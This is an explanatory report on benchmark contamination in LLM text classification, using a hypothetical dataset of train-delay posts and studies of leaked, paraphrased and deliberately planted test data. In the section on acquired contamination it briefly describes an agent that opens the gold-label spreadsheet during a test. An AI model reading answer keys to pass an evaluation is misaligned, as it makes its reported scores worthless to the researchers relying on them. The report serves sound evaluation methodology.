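# Benchmark contamination and the reliability of LLM classification on newly built text datasets

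## Why a new dataset seems to give a trustworthy score

A benchmark is a set of questions or texts with known answers. It measures a language model's ability only if the model has to work the answers out. Benchmark contamination occurs when the training data already contained the answers, or good hints to them, so a high score may reflect recall. For researchers who use large language models (LLMs) to classify texts, an obvious remedy is to collect new texts, label them by hand and test the model on those. How well this works depends on what is in the model's training data and in the new dataset.

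### What goes into a language model

An LLM predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from weighted predictors. The model turns the passage into a long list of numbers and holds an equally long list of learned weights for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives token number *k* a score, *sₖ*. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the probability of token *k* is

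$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_V}}$$

so the token whose weights best match the passage gets the highest probability. Training means adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions fit a very large body of text.

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses large amounts of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet, some of it gathered by the company's own web crawler, along with public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for the early ChatGPT. First, people wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to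 the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to imitate the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model further, using the second model's outputs as a reward signal. Developers still use human preferences, and Anthropic engages crowd workers to provide them. Another form of post-training, instruction tuning, uses existing labelled datasets that developers have rewritten as instructions with answers.

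The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data is said to end. The system card, dated 1 September 2026, gives the cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic's developer documentation refers to two dates for each model, one for reliable knowledge and one for training data, presumably because a model may have seen too little about the last few months before its cutoff to answer well about them. A text written in October 2026 therefore looks safe to use with a model whose training data ends in June.

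### Classification without examples

To classify a text with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt containing instructions, the permitted labels and the text, then takes the model's continuation as the label. This is called zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no labelled examples, although the model may have seen some in training. Fang and colleagues stress that the model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label.

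Whether a label is correct depends on the label scheme, which is the set of categories with their names and definitions. The codebook is the document that defines the scheme and gives rules for difficult cases. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared four codebooks' definitions of "protest". ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and any event where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore be correctly labelled a protest under the Consortium's codebook and correctly labelled not a protest under ACLED's.

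Human coders used to ask whether strikes count, so this kind of decision had to be made explicitly. A model instead produces plausible labels with no sign that the definition was incomplete, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure."

### A dataset of 1,000 posts

Suppose that in November 2026 a research team collects 1,000 public posts from the previous month about a city's train delays. The team writes a new codebook with four categories. A *report* describes a delay or its effects. A *request* asks for information or help. A *complaint* must name someone responsible and demand a remedy. Everything else is *other*. "Forty minutes on a freezing platform again, I hate this line" is a report under these rules, although most people would call it a complaint.

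Two coders independently label all 1,000 posts using the codebook. Where they disagree, they discuss the post and settle on one label. The final labels are called gold labels, and the team treats them as correct. The team then gives an LLM the codebook and one post at a time, and scores it by comparing its answers with the gold labels.

Real projects follow a similar process, often on a smaller scale. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real users' conversations with coding agents, two annotators refined each codebook until they agreed on every label for 10 items, before building a set of 100 gold labels per task. The project then tested 9 to 11 models on each task, with two to four prompt wordings.

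If a team tests many prompts on the same gold labels and reports the best result, part of that result is luck, even if the model never saw the texts in training. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting the labelled texts into three parts: a small one for drafting prompts, a larger one for choosing among the candidates, and a last one used only for the final score. In their example, which grades how specific students' study goals are, revising the prompt raised agreement between the model and experts from 0.22 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The imaginary team drafts its prompts on a separate batch of trial posts, so the 1,000 posts don't influence the wording.

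### What the numbers mean

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label matches the gold label. If the model matches on 820 of the 1,000 posts, its accuracy is 82%.

The model's 82% accuracy needs to be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy obtained by giving every item the most frequent label. If the gold labels are 500 reports, 250 complaints, 150 requests and 100 others, calling every post a report would score 50%, well below the model's score. If 800 of the 1,000 posts were reports, the baseline would be 80%, and 82% would be barely better than calling every post a report without reading it.

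F1 looks at one category at a time. Suppose the model labels 300 posts as complaints and 200 of those are right. Its precision is 200/300, or 67%. It has found 200 of the 250 real complaints, so its recall is 80%. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The rule that labels everything a report has an F1 of 0.67 on reports and zero on the other three categories, so its macro-F1 is only 0.17, even though its accuracy is 50%.

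Agreement between coders shows how firm the gold labels are. If the two coders gave the same label to 850 posts before discussion, their raw agreement is 85%. Some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected from two coders who assign labels at random in the same proportions, *pₑ*. If both coders used the four categories in the proportions above, *pₑ* is 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.345, and

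$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.345}{1 - 0.345} \approx 0.77$$

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two coders and to missing labels.

How the 150 disputed posts are handled can also change the reported accuracy. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) computed accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators agreed. This is defensible, since a disputed label is a poor standard, but it probably excludes the hardest texts. If the model gets 748 of the undisputed posts and 72 of the disputed ones right, excluding the disputed posts raises its accuracy from 82% to 88%.

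Agreement between two runs of the same model shows only how stable its labels are, because a model can consistently repeat a mistake. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the same label twice 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% with the randomness turned down, while pairs of trained annotators agreed 79% of the time.

### How new data became the answer

The worry about exposure took shape at the start of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and had more than 100 million users. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data and kept updating the model, partly using what people typed into it. Aiyappa and colleagues recognized that a researcher who submits a test set to ChatGPT may therefore be supplying material for the next round of training.

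Aiyappa and colleagues studied stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text favours or opposes a given target. At the end of December 2022, another team had published ChatGPT's zero-shot scores on two public sets of labelled tweets, SemEval 2016 Task 6 and P-Stance. Aiyappa's team gave the same prompt to later versions of ChatGPT. On 860 SemEval tweets about Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and the legalisation of abortion, the version of 30 January 2023 beat the published macro-F1 by eight to nine points for each target. For Clinton, the score rose from 78.0 to 86.9.

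This is suggestive at most. By the version of 13 February, the average gain on those targets had shrunk to under two points, and on P-Stance it was about a quarter of a point, which is not what one would expect if test data were steadily leaking in. The procedure had also changed. The January answers came from long chat sessions in which earlier tweets could influence later answers, while in February every tweet got a fresh session. The model may also simply have improved. The study acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove leakage. Its lasting point is that nobody outside the company could rule leakage out, with one exception: assurance is difficult "unless the evaluation is completely novel".

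A follow-up shows that the question is much easier to answer with an open model. Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, chose a Google model whose training data they could inspect. They searched the pretraining text for the SemEval tweets, and for a hashtag that every tweet in that dataset carries, and found neither. For P-Stance they needed only the dates, because its tweets come from the 2020 election campaign and the pretraining text comes from April 2019. The instruction-tuning data was newer, so they had to search it. They found neither test set, but they did find other stance datasets, including one for classifying whether an argument is for or against a topic such as abortion. They still called their test truly zero-shot because none of those datasets contained English tweets. That seems generous, given how similar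 the tasks are.

Nobody can run such a search on a closed model, so the natural substitute is to test it on new texts. Most of the tweets and news articles in a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues dated from 2022 or earlier, so they added 500 tweets from January 2023 to address the objection that ChatGPT might have memorised the rest. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023) used a new sample of 2023 tweets for the same reason.

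When Gilardi and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether tweets were about content moderation, it was right on 70% of the tweets from 2020 and 2021 and 59% of the new ones. They attributed the low score to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt gave no examples, and saw no sign that memorisation was a major issue. They may be right, but memorisation of the older tweets would also produce a drop like this, and the two samples differ in subject matter as well as date. With only two categories, the 59% is also hard to interpret without the majority baseline.

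Old benchmarks have become harder to trust. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have only been pretrained, on 20 benchmarks. When given a few test examples to continue from, some of the models wrote out other test examples, including the options and answers. A team that builds its own dataset this month has good reason to think it has avoided this problem.

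### The inference in four steps

For the train posts, the reasoning from "new" to "trustworthy" runs as follows.

1. The team built the dataset recently.
2. So the model has met neither the items nor what settles their labels.
3. So its score comes from reading each text and applying the supplied definitions.
4. So the score shows how well the model will label other texts of the kind.

Step 1 is a matter of record. Any of the other three can fail while the 82% looks exactly the same.

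Step 2 fails if the posts, their labels, the facts behind them or the label scheme reached the model in training or during the test. This can happen when a new dataset contains some older material.

Step 3 fails if the model gets the right label some other way, such as from memory or from the everyday meaning of a word like "complaint".

Step 4 fails if the texts the team later labels differ from the 1,000 test posts in ways that change the model's accuracy. Posts about another city or a fare rise might differ in this way.

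## What counts as contamination, and how a new dataset comes to have it

The model's training data ends in June, so it can't include the October train posts. Step 2 also requires that the model has not been exposed to anything else that determines their labels.

### Texts, labels and tasks

Exposure means that the model has seen, in training or during the test, information that bears on the answer to an item. Suppose the team repeats its test next year on a model whose training data runs to the end of 2026. The October posts are public, so a web crawler may well have collected them. If the model was trained on them, this would be text exposure, which means that the model has seen the text of an item but not necessarily its gold label. It may have seen "Forty minutes on a freezing platform again, I hate this line", but the web page did not include the team's label for the post, *report*.

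Pair exposure means the model has seen a text together with its gold label. It happens if the team puts its spreadsheet online and a crawler picks it up. It can also happen before anyone builds the dataset. If a team collects product reviews and uses the star ratings as gold labels, those pairs were already on the web.

Even when test labels appear in its pretraining text, a model can memorise them without using them, so it may not benefit. *Data Contamination* (2022) included half of a labelled test set in a model's pretraining text and left out the other half. It measured memorisation of the labels after pretraining, and separately measured the gain on the seen half after further training on the task.

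Task contamination means that the model was trained on other labelled examples of the same task, so the test is not zero-shot. For example, instruction-tuning data containing 5,000 tweets from bus passengers, sorted into complaints, requests and the rest, would contaminate the train team's task even if it included no posts about trains. The argument dataset that Aiyappa's team found in FlanT5-XXL's instruction-tuning data is close to a real example of this.

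Before ChatGPT, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguished texts alone ("input contamination") from texts paired with labels ("input-and-label contamination"). It treats a test set as unusable if its labels are in the pretraining data. It describes unlabelled training-set texts as generally harmless for classification but potentially misleading in few-shot and zero-shot tests.

Information about a dataset as a whole can also leak into a model's training data. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, include a benchmark's metadata and label distribution in what can leak. If the team's project page mentions that half the posts are reports, a model trained on that page may guess *report* when a post is unclear. The codebook can leak in the same way.

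### When exposure becomes contamination

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. It then describes the contaminated training data as a transformed version of the test set. This description covers leaked or paraphrased datasets, but not information that predates the dataset.

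*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly but adds a condition. Prior access counts as contamination when it lets the system achieve its score by means other than the ability the score is claimed to show. The same exposure can therefore contaminate one test but not another.

The condition is needed because general knowledge of the subject can be part of the ability being measured. For example, a reader has to know that Smith runs the rail operator to see that the post "Smith should resign, and we want our money back" names someone responsible. The coders knew this, and the model may have learned it from old news. If the team wants posts labelled as a well-informed local would, this knowledge is part of the ability, and the model can use it on the next thousand posts too. It would be contamination only if the team claimed that the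 model can label posts using only their text and the codebook.

It often helps to ask whether the model would have the same advantage on the texts that the team will label later. Knowing who Smith is would help it with other posts about the trains, but remembering that post 417 is a complaint would not help it with those posts.

### Five types, sorted by the remedy that fails

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types. In four of them, the information arrives in training and concerns the item, its source, a later outcome or the whole class of such items. In the fifth, it arrives during the test. The usual remedy for each type does not remove the next.

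| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy it survives | How the train dataset could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | None; holding the test set out stops it | The labelled file goes online before a later model's training |
| Derivative | The material the item came from | Holding the test set out | The team adds posts from 2024, which have been public ever since |
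| Temporal | The outcome that settles the label | Checking where the source material came from | The label is whether a rumoured line closure happened, and a later model has read the news |
| Distributional | The pattern that such items share | Building the items after the cutoff | The training data included labelled complaints about buses |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Every control on the training data | The model can open the folder that holds the gold labels |

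Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that holding out a private test set prevents only the first type, direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, because they class a case as direct if holding the dataset out would have prevented it. The claim also slightly understates the benefit of privacy, since a web search can't find labels that aren't online. But it holds in practice, because keeping the gold labels on an office computer doesn't prevent contamination from posts that were already public or from other people's labelled complaints.

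The types are harder to apply than to state. Angulo and colleagues gave two outside coders a manual and a set of system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. The coders recorded how fully each document reported its controls against each of the five types, and also coded three other variables. For the 29 documents in the main round, the median kappa for agreement between the coders was 0.21 across the eight variables, and the highest was 0.35.

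The coders agreed on derivative contamination 79% of the time, but the kappa was zero. Hardly any document mentioned it, and two coders who nearly always wrote "absent" would agree about as often by chance. Rarity doesn't explain the poor agreement on the acquired type, where the coders often disagreed about whether it applied at all.

The coders judged what documents disclosed, so the result doesn't show that a team would misjudge its own dataset. It does suggest using the five types as a checklist, without relying much on which type a case is assigned.

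### Old texts with new labels

A team can build a new dataset quickly by applying its own codebook to texts that have been public for years. Holding back the labels wouldn't have kept the texts out of the training data, so by Angulo and colleagues' question this is derivative contamination, even though the training data may contain each item word for word. In this report's terms, it is text exposure without pair exposure. Several experiments bear on whether it inflates the score.

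Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, trained language models further on unlabelled texts from 25 classification datasets. One version used the test texts and the other used different texts from the same dataset. Dubey then compared the two versions on the same test items.

Extra pretraining raised the average accuracy of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, by 2 to 6 points. Both models were also trained on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Including the test's own texts in the pretraining changed accuracy by less than half a point on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

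A second experiment is closer to the train team's situation. Dubey trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on complete prompts with instructions and label names but no answers, then tested it zero-shot. Accuracy rose again, and the test's own prompts again had no advantage, doing better than other prompts on 12 of the tasks and worse on 13.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *CoreEval* with eight open models. On tweets labelled for emotion, irony and stance, training on the test texts without labels changed each model's macro-F1 by less than one point, while training on the texts with their labels raised it every time.

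Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, report a contrary result. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch and tested them on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the test texts to the pretraining data raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%, while adding the texts with prompts and labels raised it only to 51.0%. However, about 56% of the test items were positive, so all three models did worse than a rule that calls everything positive. The differences between them are therefore a poor guide to how contamination affects models that can do the task.

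Training on a text without its label is therefore exposure, but probably not contamination if the label depends on the team's own codebook. This is uncertain because Dubey, like Zhao and colleagues, added the texts after pretraining, and a model trained on them during pretraining might behave differently. The exposure is still worth reporting, partly because it can trigger tests for contamination. On one dataset of news topics, a statistical test flagged the model trained on the unlabelled test texts (*p* = 0.015), although Dubey found no inflation there.

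The assessment changes if the source also contains the answer. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports. The benchmark itself never leaks, but a model can recall details of each case from the reports. A classification dataset has the same problem if a team takes public accident reports, removes the conclusions and asks a model to label the cause of each accident from the remaining narrative. Although the dataset is new, the cause has been on the web since the investigators published it, in the same document as the narrative. For practical purposes this is pair exposure, and keeping the dataset secret would not have prevented it.

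### Pilot runs before release

Users can also leak a dataset themselves by entering it into a chatbot. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed research that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used ChatGPT's web interface. OpenAI's 2023 policy allowed it to train on what people typed there, but not on data sent through its API. Together, the 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, in several cases with the labels.

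This figure estimates what OpenAI could have used. The reviewers assumed that researchers had entered a whole dataset if their paper mentioned no sampling, which pushes the figure up. Users could opt out of having their data used, but the reviewers found no sign that any of these researchers had.

A new dataset is most at risk of contamination before its release. A coder might paste the codebook and 30 posts into a chat window to test the definitions, then correct the model's mistakes by explaining, for example, that a post is a *report* because it doesn't demand anything. The model's developer then has texts, labels and reasons months before the team publishes anything. Balloccu and colleagues note that their review couldn't capture such trials because papers rarely report them. They also doubt that a developer could filter the material out, since the texts are embedded in prompts, often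 in altered form.

The train team drafted its prompts on a separate batch of trial posts, so a careless pilot would have leaked the codebook and some worked examples but none of the 1,000 test posts. That would be task contamination without pair exposure. The leak couldn't have affected a model that had finished training before the pilot, but it would matter if the team later tested a newer model or if the developer updated the model without changing its name.

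Balloccu and colleagues argue that prompts are valuable training material even without labels, because they come with instructions. In Dubey's experiment with Mistral, training on prompts did help, but prompts from the test set helped no more than other prompts for the same task. The gain should therefore carry over to other texts of the same kind. Policies on user data differ between services and change over time, so a team has to check the terms of the service it uses.

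### Outcomes the model may already know

In some datasets, the label records something nobody could have known when the text appeared, such as whether a rumour proved true or whether a company's shares rose. A model trained after the event may reproduce the outcome from its training data rather than predict it from the text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested for this using bills in the US Congress.

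Ludwig and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced between 1973 and 2016, such as one about redrawing the boundary of Crater Lake National Park. They asked it to predict whether each bill passed the House and whether it passed the Senate. Its accuracy was 91.2% for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. They attribute these scores to the likely presence of the bills' text in the training data.

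The scores don't need that explanation, because few bills pass. The majority baseline beats GPT-4o in both chambers:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bills that passed | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 92.6% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Share of passed bills that GPT-4o identified | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Share of failed bills that GPT-4o expected to pass | 3.1% | 3.1% |

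The last two rows, which come from the study's appendix, are more informative than the accuracy. Of the 10,000 bills, 740 passed the House and 9,260 didn't. GPT-4o therefore predicted passage correctly for about 147 bills and wrongly for about 287, so about a third of its predictions of passage were right. Picking bills at random would have been right 7.4% of the time.

The model clearly had some useful information, but these figures can't show whether it had memorised some outcomes or identified minor, uncontroversial bills, which tend to pass. It probably hadn't memorised outcomes in general, because it missed four-fifths of the bills that passed.

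Ludwig and colleagues found the evidence of exposure in a second test, in which they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It completed 344 descriptions word for word. A model could guess some endings because bills use stock phrases, but one of the exact matches includes a series of specific provisions on cleaning up polluted industrial land, which would be very hard to guess. The number of bills in the training data is probably much higher than 344, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

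Ludwig and colleagues also report that the other completions were close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.38 for random pairs of bills. This adds little, because the completions they print include the half that the model was given, which we would expect to make the similarity high.

The exact completions are strong evidence that the model had seen the text. They don't show that it had seen the descriptions together with the outcomes, which it would need to have done to predict passage from memory.

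Ludwig and colleagues then told the model to ignore anything that happened after a bill's introduction, but it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. This is unsurprising, since a prompt doesn't remove anything from the model's weights.

In a repeat of the completion test on 10,000 financial news headlines from 2019, GPT-4o completed 60 exactly, and 73 when told to disregard later information. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the instruction evidently didn't help. One exact match was a headline about an analyst's report on Activision Blizzard, which ended with a new price target of 62. Familiarity with the style of such headlines wouldn't supply that number.

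Ludwig and colleagues also cite an experiment by Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa in which a model's answers contained knowledge of later events. Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

Whether an answer that became known later contaminates a test depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can forecast which bills will pass, a model that remembers the results can score well without forecasting. Ludwig and colleagues also use the same bills for a different task, in which a model assigns each one to a policy topic such as health or defence. Knowing that a bill passed is harmless in that task. The risk is that the model has seen the topic codes already published for these bills, which would not help it forecast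 whether they pass.

The standard precaution is to use only events from after the training cutoff, which works if the cutoff is right. Angulo and colleagues point out that developers report their own cutoffs and outsiders can't verify them for closed models. Later rounds of training can also add newer material. Ludwig and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on the stated dates. They also cite a study in which GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts changed from month to month without an announced update. The four months between June and October give the train team some margin, but a dataset of posts from the first week of July would have almost none.

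### New items on an old pattern

Suppose a blog about the train project reworded the freezing-platform post as "Stood on an icy platform for forty minutes again. Can't stand this line", and added that the team had labelled it a *report*. A search for the original wording would miss this version, but a model trained on the blog would have seen the item and its answer. Angulo and colleagues count a paraphrased item as direct contamination, because holding the dataset out would have prevented it. They cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks after training on reworded test items.

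That classification seems right as long as the paraphrase keeps the features that determine the label under the codebook. If the blog had added "and the operator owes us a refund", its version would name someone responsible and demand a remedy, which would make it a *complaint*. A model that had memorized that version would then be more likely to mislabel the original.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a large-scale search for reworded test items. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that looks different from a test item but shares its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on such examples soft contamination.

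Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. For each test item, they retrieved the training examples closest in meaning, and a second model judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of text, and the best one in the study removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

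To see whether this matters, they trained three open models on ordinary instruction data, with and without added duplicates of puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The data with duplicates had four copies of each puzzle from one half of the set, among 10,000 examples. On the other half, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained without. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were only similar to MuSR puzzles produced no such gain.

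They call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. The benchmark they compared with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, which makes a change difficult to detect. Duplicates of the Python exercises also raised the score on a related coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. They used their estimate for the Python exercises, four per 10,000, as the dose because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

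All of this concerns code and puzzles, so it applies to text classification only by analogy. The closest equivalent is probably a borrowed label scheme. If the train team had taken its categories and definitions from a published dataset about buses, the model would have learned the rule for labelling the train posts from any labelled bus posts in its training data. Writing a new codebook reduces this risk.

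Task contamination belongs to the distributional type. Angulo and colleagues list earlier work on it under the temporal type, but by their own definitions, practice on other items of the same kind is distributional. They also note that distributional contamination is hard to spot because it changes what a score measures. If the team only wants correct labels for train posts, it doesn't matter that the model practised on bus posts. It would matter if the team reported the 82% as evidence that the model can apply an unfamiliar codebook without examples.

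A language model that writes items for a new dataset can also bring old material into it. The train team has only 150 requests, so it might use a model to invent 100 more, or to reword some old posts so that nobody could find them by searching. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model may reintroduce contamination by drawing on its own training data when it rewrites test items. The invented requests would probably be typical of those in the writing model's training data, which would make them easier than real posts for a tested model trained on similar web pages. Rewriting can also change the correct label, so human coders would have to relabel the new versions.

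### Answers found during the test

Acquired contamination happens during the test, whatever the model was trained on. If the model can search the web, it may find the texts, their labels or a discussion of them, however recent the dataset is. Access to files creates the same risk offline. An agent working through a folder of posts may open the spreadsheet with the gold labels, and its accuracy would then be meaningless even if a person had just written every post.

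Angulo and colleagues stress that this type of contamination is specific to a particular run. The makers of a dataset can't rule it out for later users, so whoever reports a score has to record what the model could access. The train team sends the model one post at a time, with the codebook and no tools, so it can't look up an answer.

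## How much exposure changes a reported accuracy

If the train team puts its labelled file online, a model released the following year may have trained on it. The team would then need to know how many of the 1,000 posts the model classifies correctly only because it trained on them.

### The same items with and without exposure

Inflation is the reported accuracy minus the accuracy the same model would have had on the same items without exposure. If a model gets 750 of 1,000 posts right, and would have got 700 right had the file never entered its training data, the inflation is 5 percentage points. Nobody can observe the 700 if the model has trained on the file, so estimating inflation requires a substitute for that number.

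The easiest way to estimate how much exposure changes a model's reported accuracy is to compare it with the model's accuracy on items it hasn't seen. Since GPT-3, many developers have sorted benchmark questions into "clean" and "dirty" by searching the training data for shared word sequences. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that Meta, in its Llama 3 report, estimated possible gains from contamination of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

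Exposed items may be easier than the rest. Other websites probably quote some train posts more than others, and the most quoted may be the angriest and clearest complaints. Suppose the model gets 95% of the exposed posts right and 70% of the rest. If it would have got 90% of the exposed posts right without exposure, then exposure explains only 5 points of the 25-point gap.

Randomly choosing which items enter the training data makes the exposed and unexposed items equally difficult on average, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates the effect of exposure. If training on the exposed items also improves accuracy on the unexposed ones, this difference understates the full effect. Measuring the full effect requires a second model, trained in the same way but without any of the items.

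### From exposed items to a reported score

Let *c* be the share of items that the model has seen. The reported accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$\text{reported accuracy} = (1-c) \times \text{accuracy on unexposed items} + c \times \text{accuracy on exposed items}$$

If the model has seen 20% of the posts and gets 95% of those right, against 70% of the others, the result is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.75. The inflation depends on how the model would have done on the exposed posts without having seen them, which the formula doesn't contain:

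| Accuracy on the exposed posts without exposure | Accuracy on all posts without exposure | Reported accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (as hard as the others) | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% (easier) | 74% | 75% | 1 point |
| 50% (harder) | 66% | 75% | 9 points |

These figures assume that exposure to some posts doesn't help with the others.

A team that reports 75% would normally add a 95% sampling interval, which allows for the luck of having drawn these posts and not others. For accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is roughly

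$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is ±2.7 points for 1,000 posts and ±6 points for 200. An inflation of 5 points is nearly twice the margin in the larger test but falls within it in the smaller one. Collecting more posts narrows the margin but doesn't reduce the inflation if the same share is exposed. With 10,000 posts, a fifth of them exposed, the team would report 75% ± 0.8 points, while the true figure would still be 70%.

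Sampling error also makes small effects hard to study. Dubey drew 20 samples from each dataset and found no inflation in accuracy from unlabelled test texts. With only one sample per dataset, the zero-shot experiment would have had about a 50% chance of showing a significant effect in either direction.

### When exposure falls on one category or one model

Exposure can distort F1 much more than accuracy if it is concentrated in a rare category. The model from the original test classifies 820 posts correctly. If it identifies only 40 of the 100 posts in the *other* category and wrongly puts 40 more there, its precision for *other* is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 0.44.

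Suppose an otherwise identical model has trained on those 100 posts with their labels and classifies 95 of them correctly. Its precision for *other* is 70%, its recall 95% and its F1 0.81. Accuracy rises from 82% to 87.5%, and the higher F1 for *other* alone raises macro-F1 by 9 points. Scores for the remaining categories change too. If the first model had misclassified 30 of those posts as complaints, correcting them raises the F1 for complaints from 0.73 to 0.77, even though the second model did not train on any complaints from the dataset.

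Unequal exposure can also reverse a ranking. If exposure raises a model's reported accuracy to 75% when its true accuracy is 70%, the model will rank above an unexposed model that scores 73%. The order flips whenever the weaker model's extra inflation exceeds the true gap between the models.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models and deliberately included the test sets of popular benchmarks in the later training of one variant, Garlic. The training mixture for another variant, Pepper, included the benchmarks' training sets but not their test sets. With 8 billion parameters, Pepper averaged 57.0% across 12 tests, behind OLMo 2 (62.2%), Llama 3.1 (63.5%) and Qwen2 (64.7%). Garlic averaged 65.2%, ahead of all three.

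Inflation probably doesn't account for the whole 8-point rise. The two variants' training mixtures differed in other ways, and Garlic also improved on some tests that Godey and colleagues had kept out of its training data. On CareQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the gain reached 17 points. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, but ANLI, one of the excluded tests, is closer to text classification because the model labels how two passages relate. The contaminated versions scored between 39.8% and 41.2% on ANLI, against 40.5% for Pepper.

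The 8-billion-parameter model did not match Qwen2 until test sets made up about 16% of the final training mixture. At the higher doses, the model trained on the test data hundreds of times. An accidental leak would rarely cause that much exposure.

### Experiments that plant the answers

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure using database queries and short Python programs, each with one value missing. For each task, the model sees an arbitrary key and four candidate values. A private list determines which value goes with the key, and nothing in the task reveals the match, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

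Singh used 1,024 tasks of each type and two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and task type, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model. One adapter learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest. Every task *f* therefore has an average score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that didn't, and the effect is the mean difference over all *N* tasks:

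$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\left(\bar{Y}_f^{\,\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_f^{\,\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Because each task serves as its own comparison, the exposed tasks can't be easier than the unexposed ones.

Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset. Mistral gained 3.2 points on queries and 7.2 on Python. Gemma gained 10.7 points on queries, from 25.0% to 35.7%, and 4.3 on Python. The 95% interval for each gain excludes zero.

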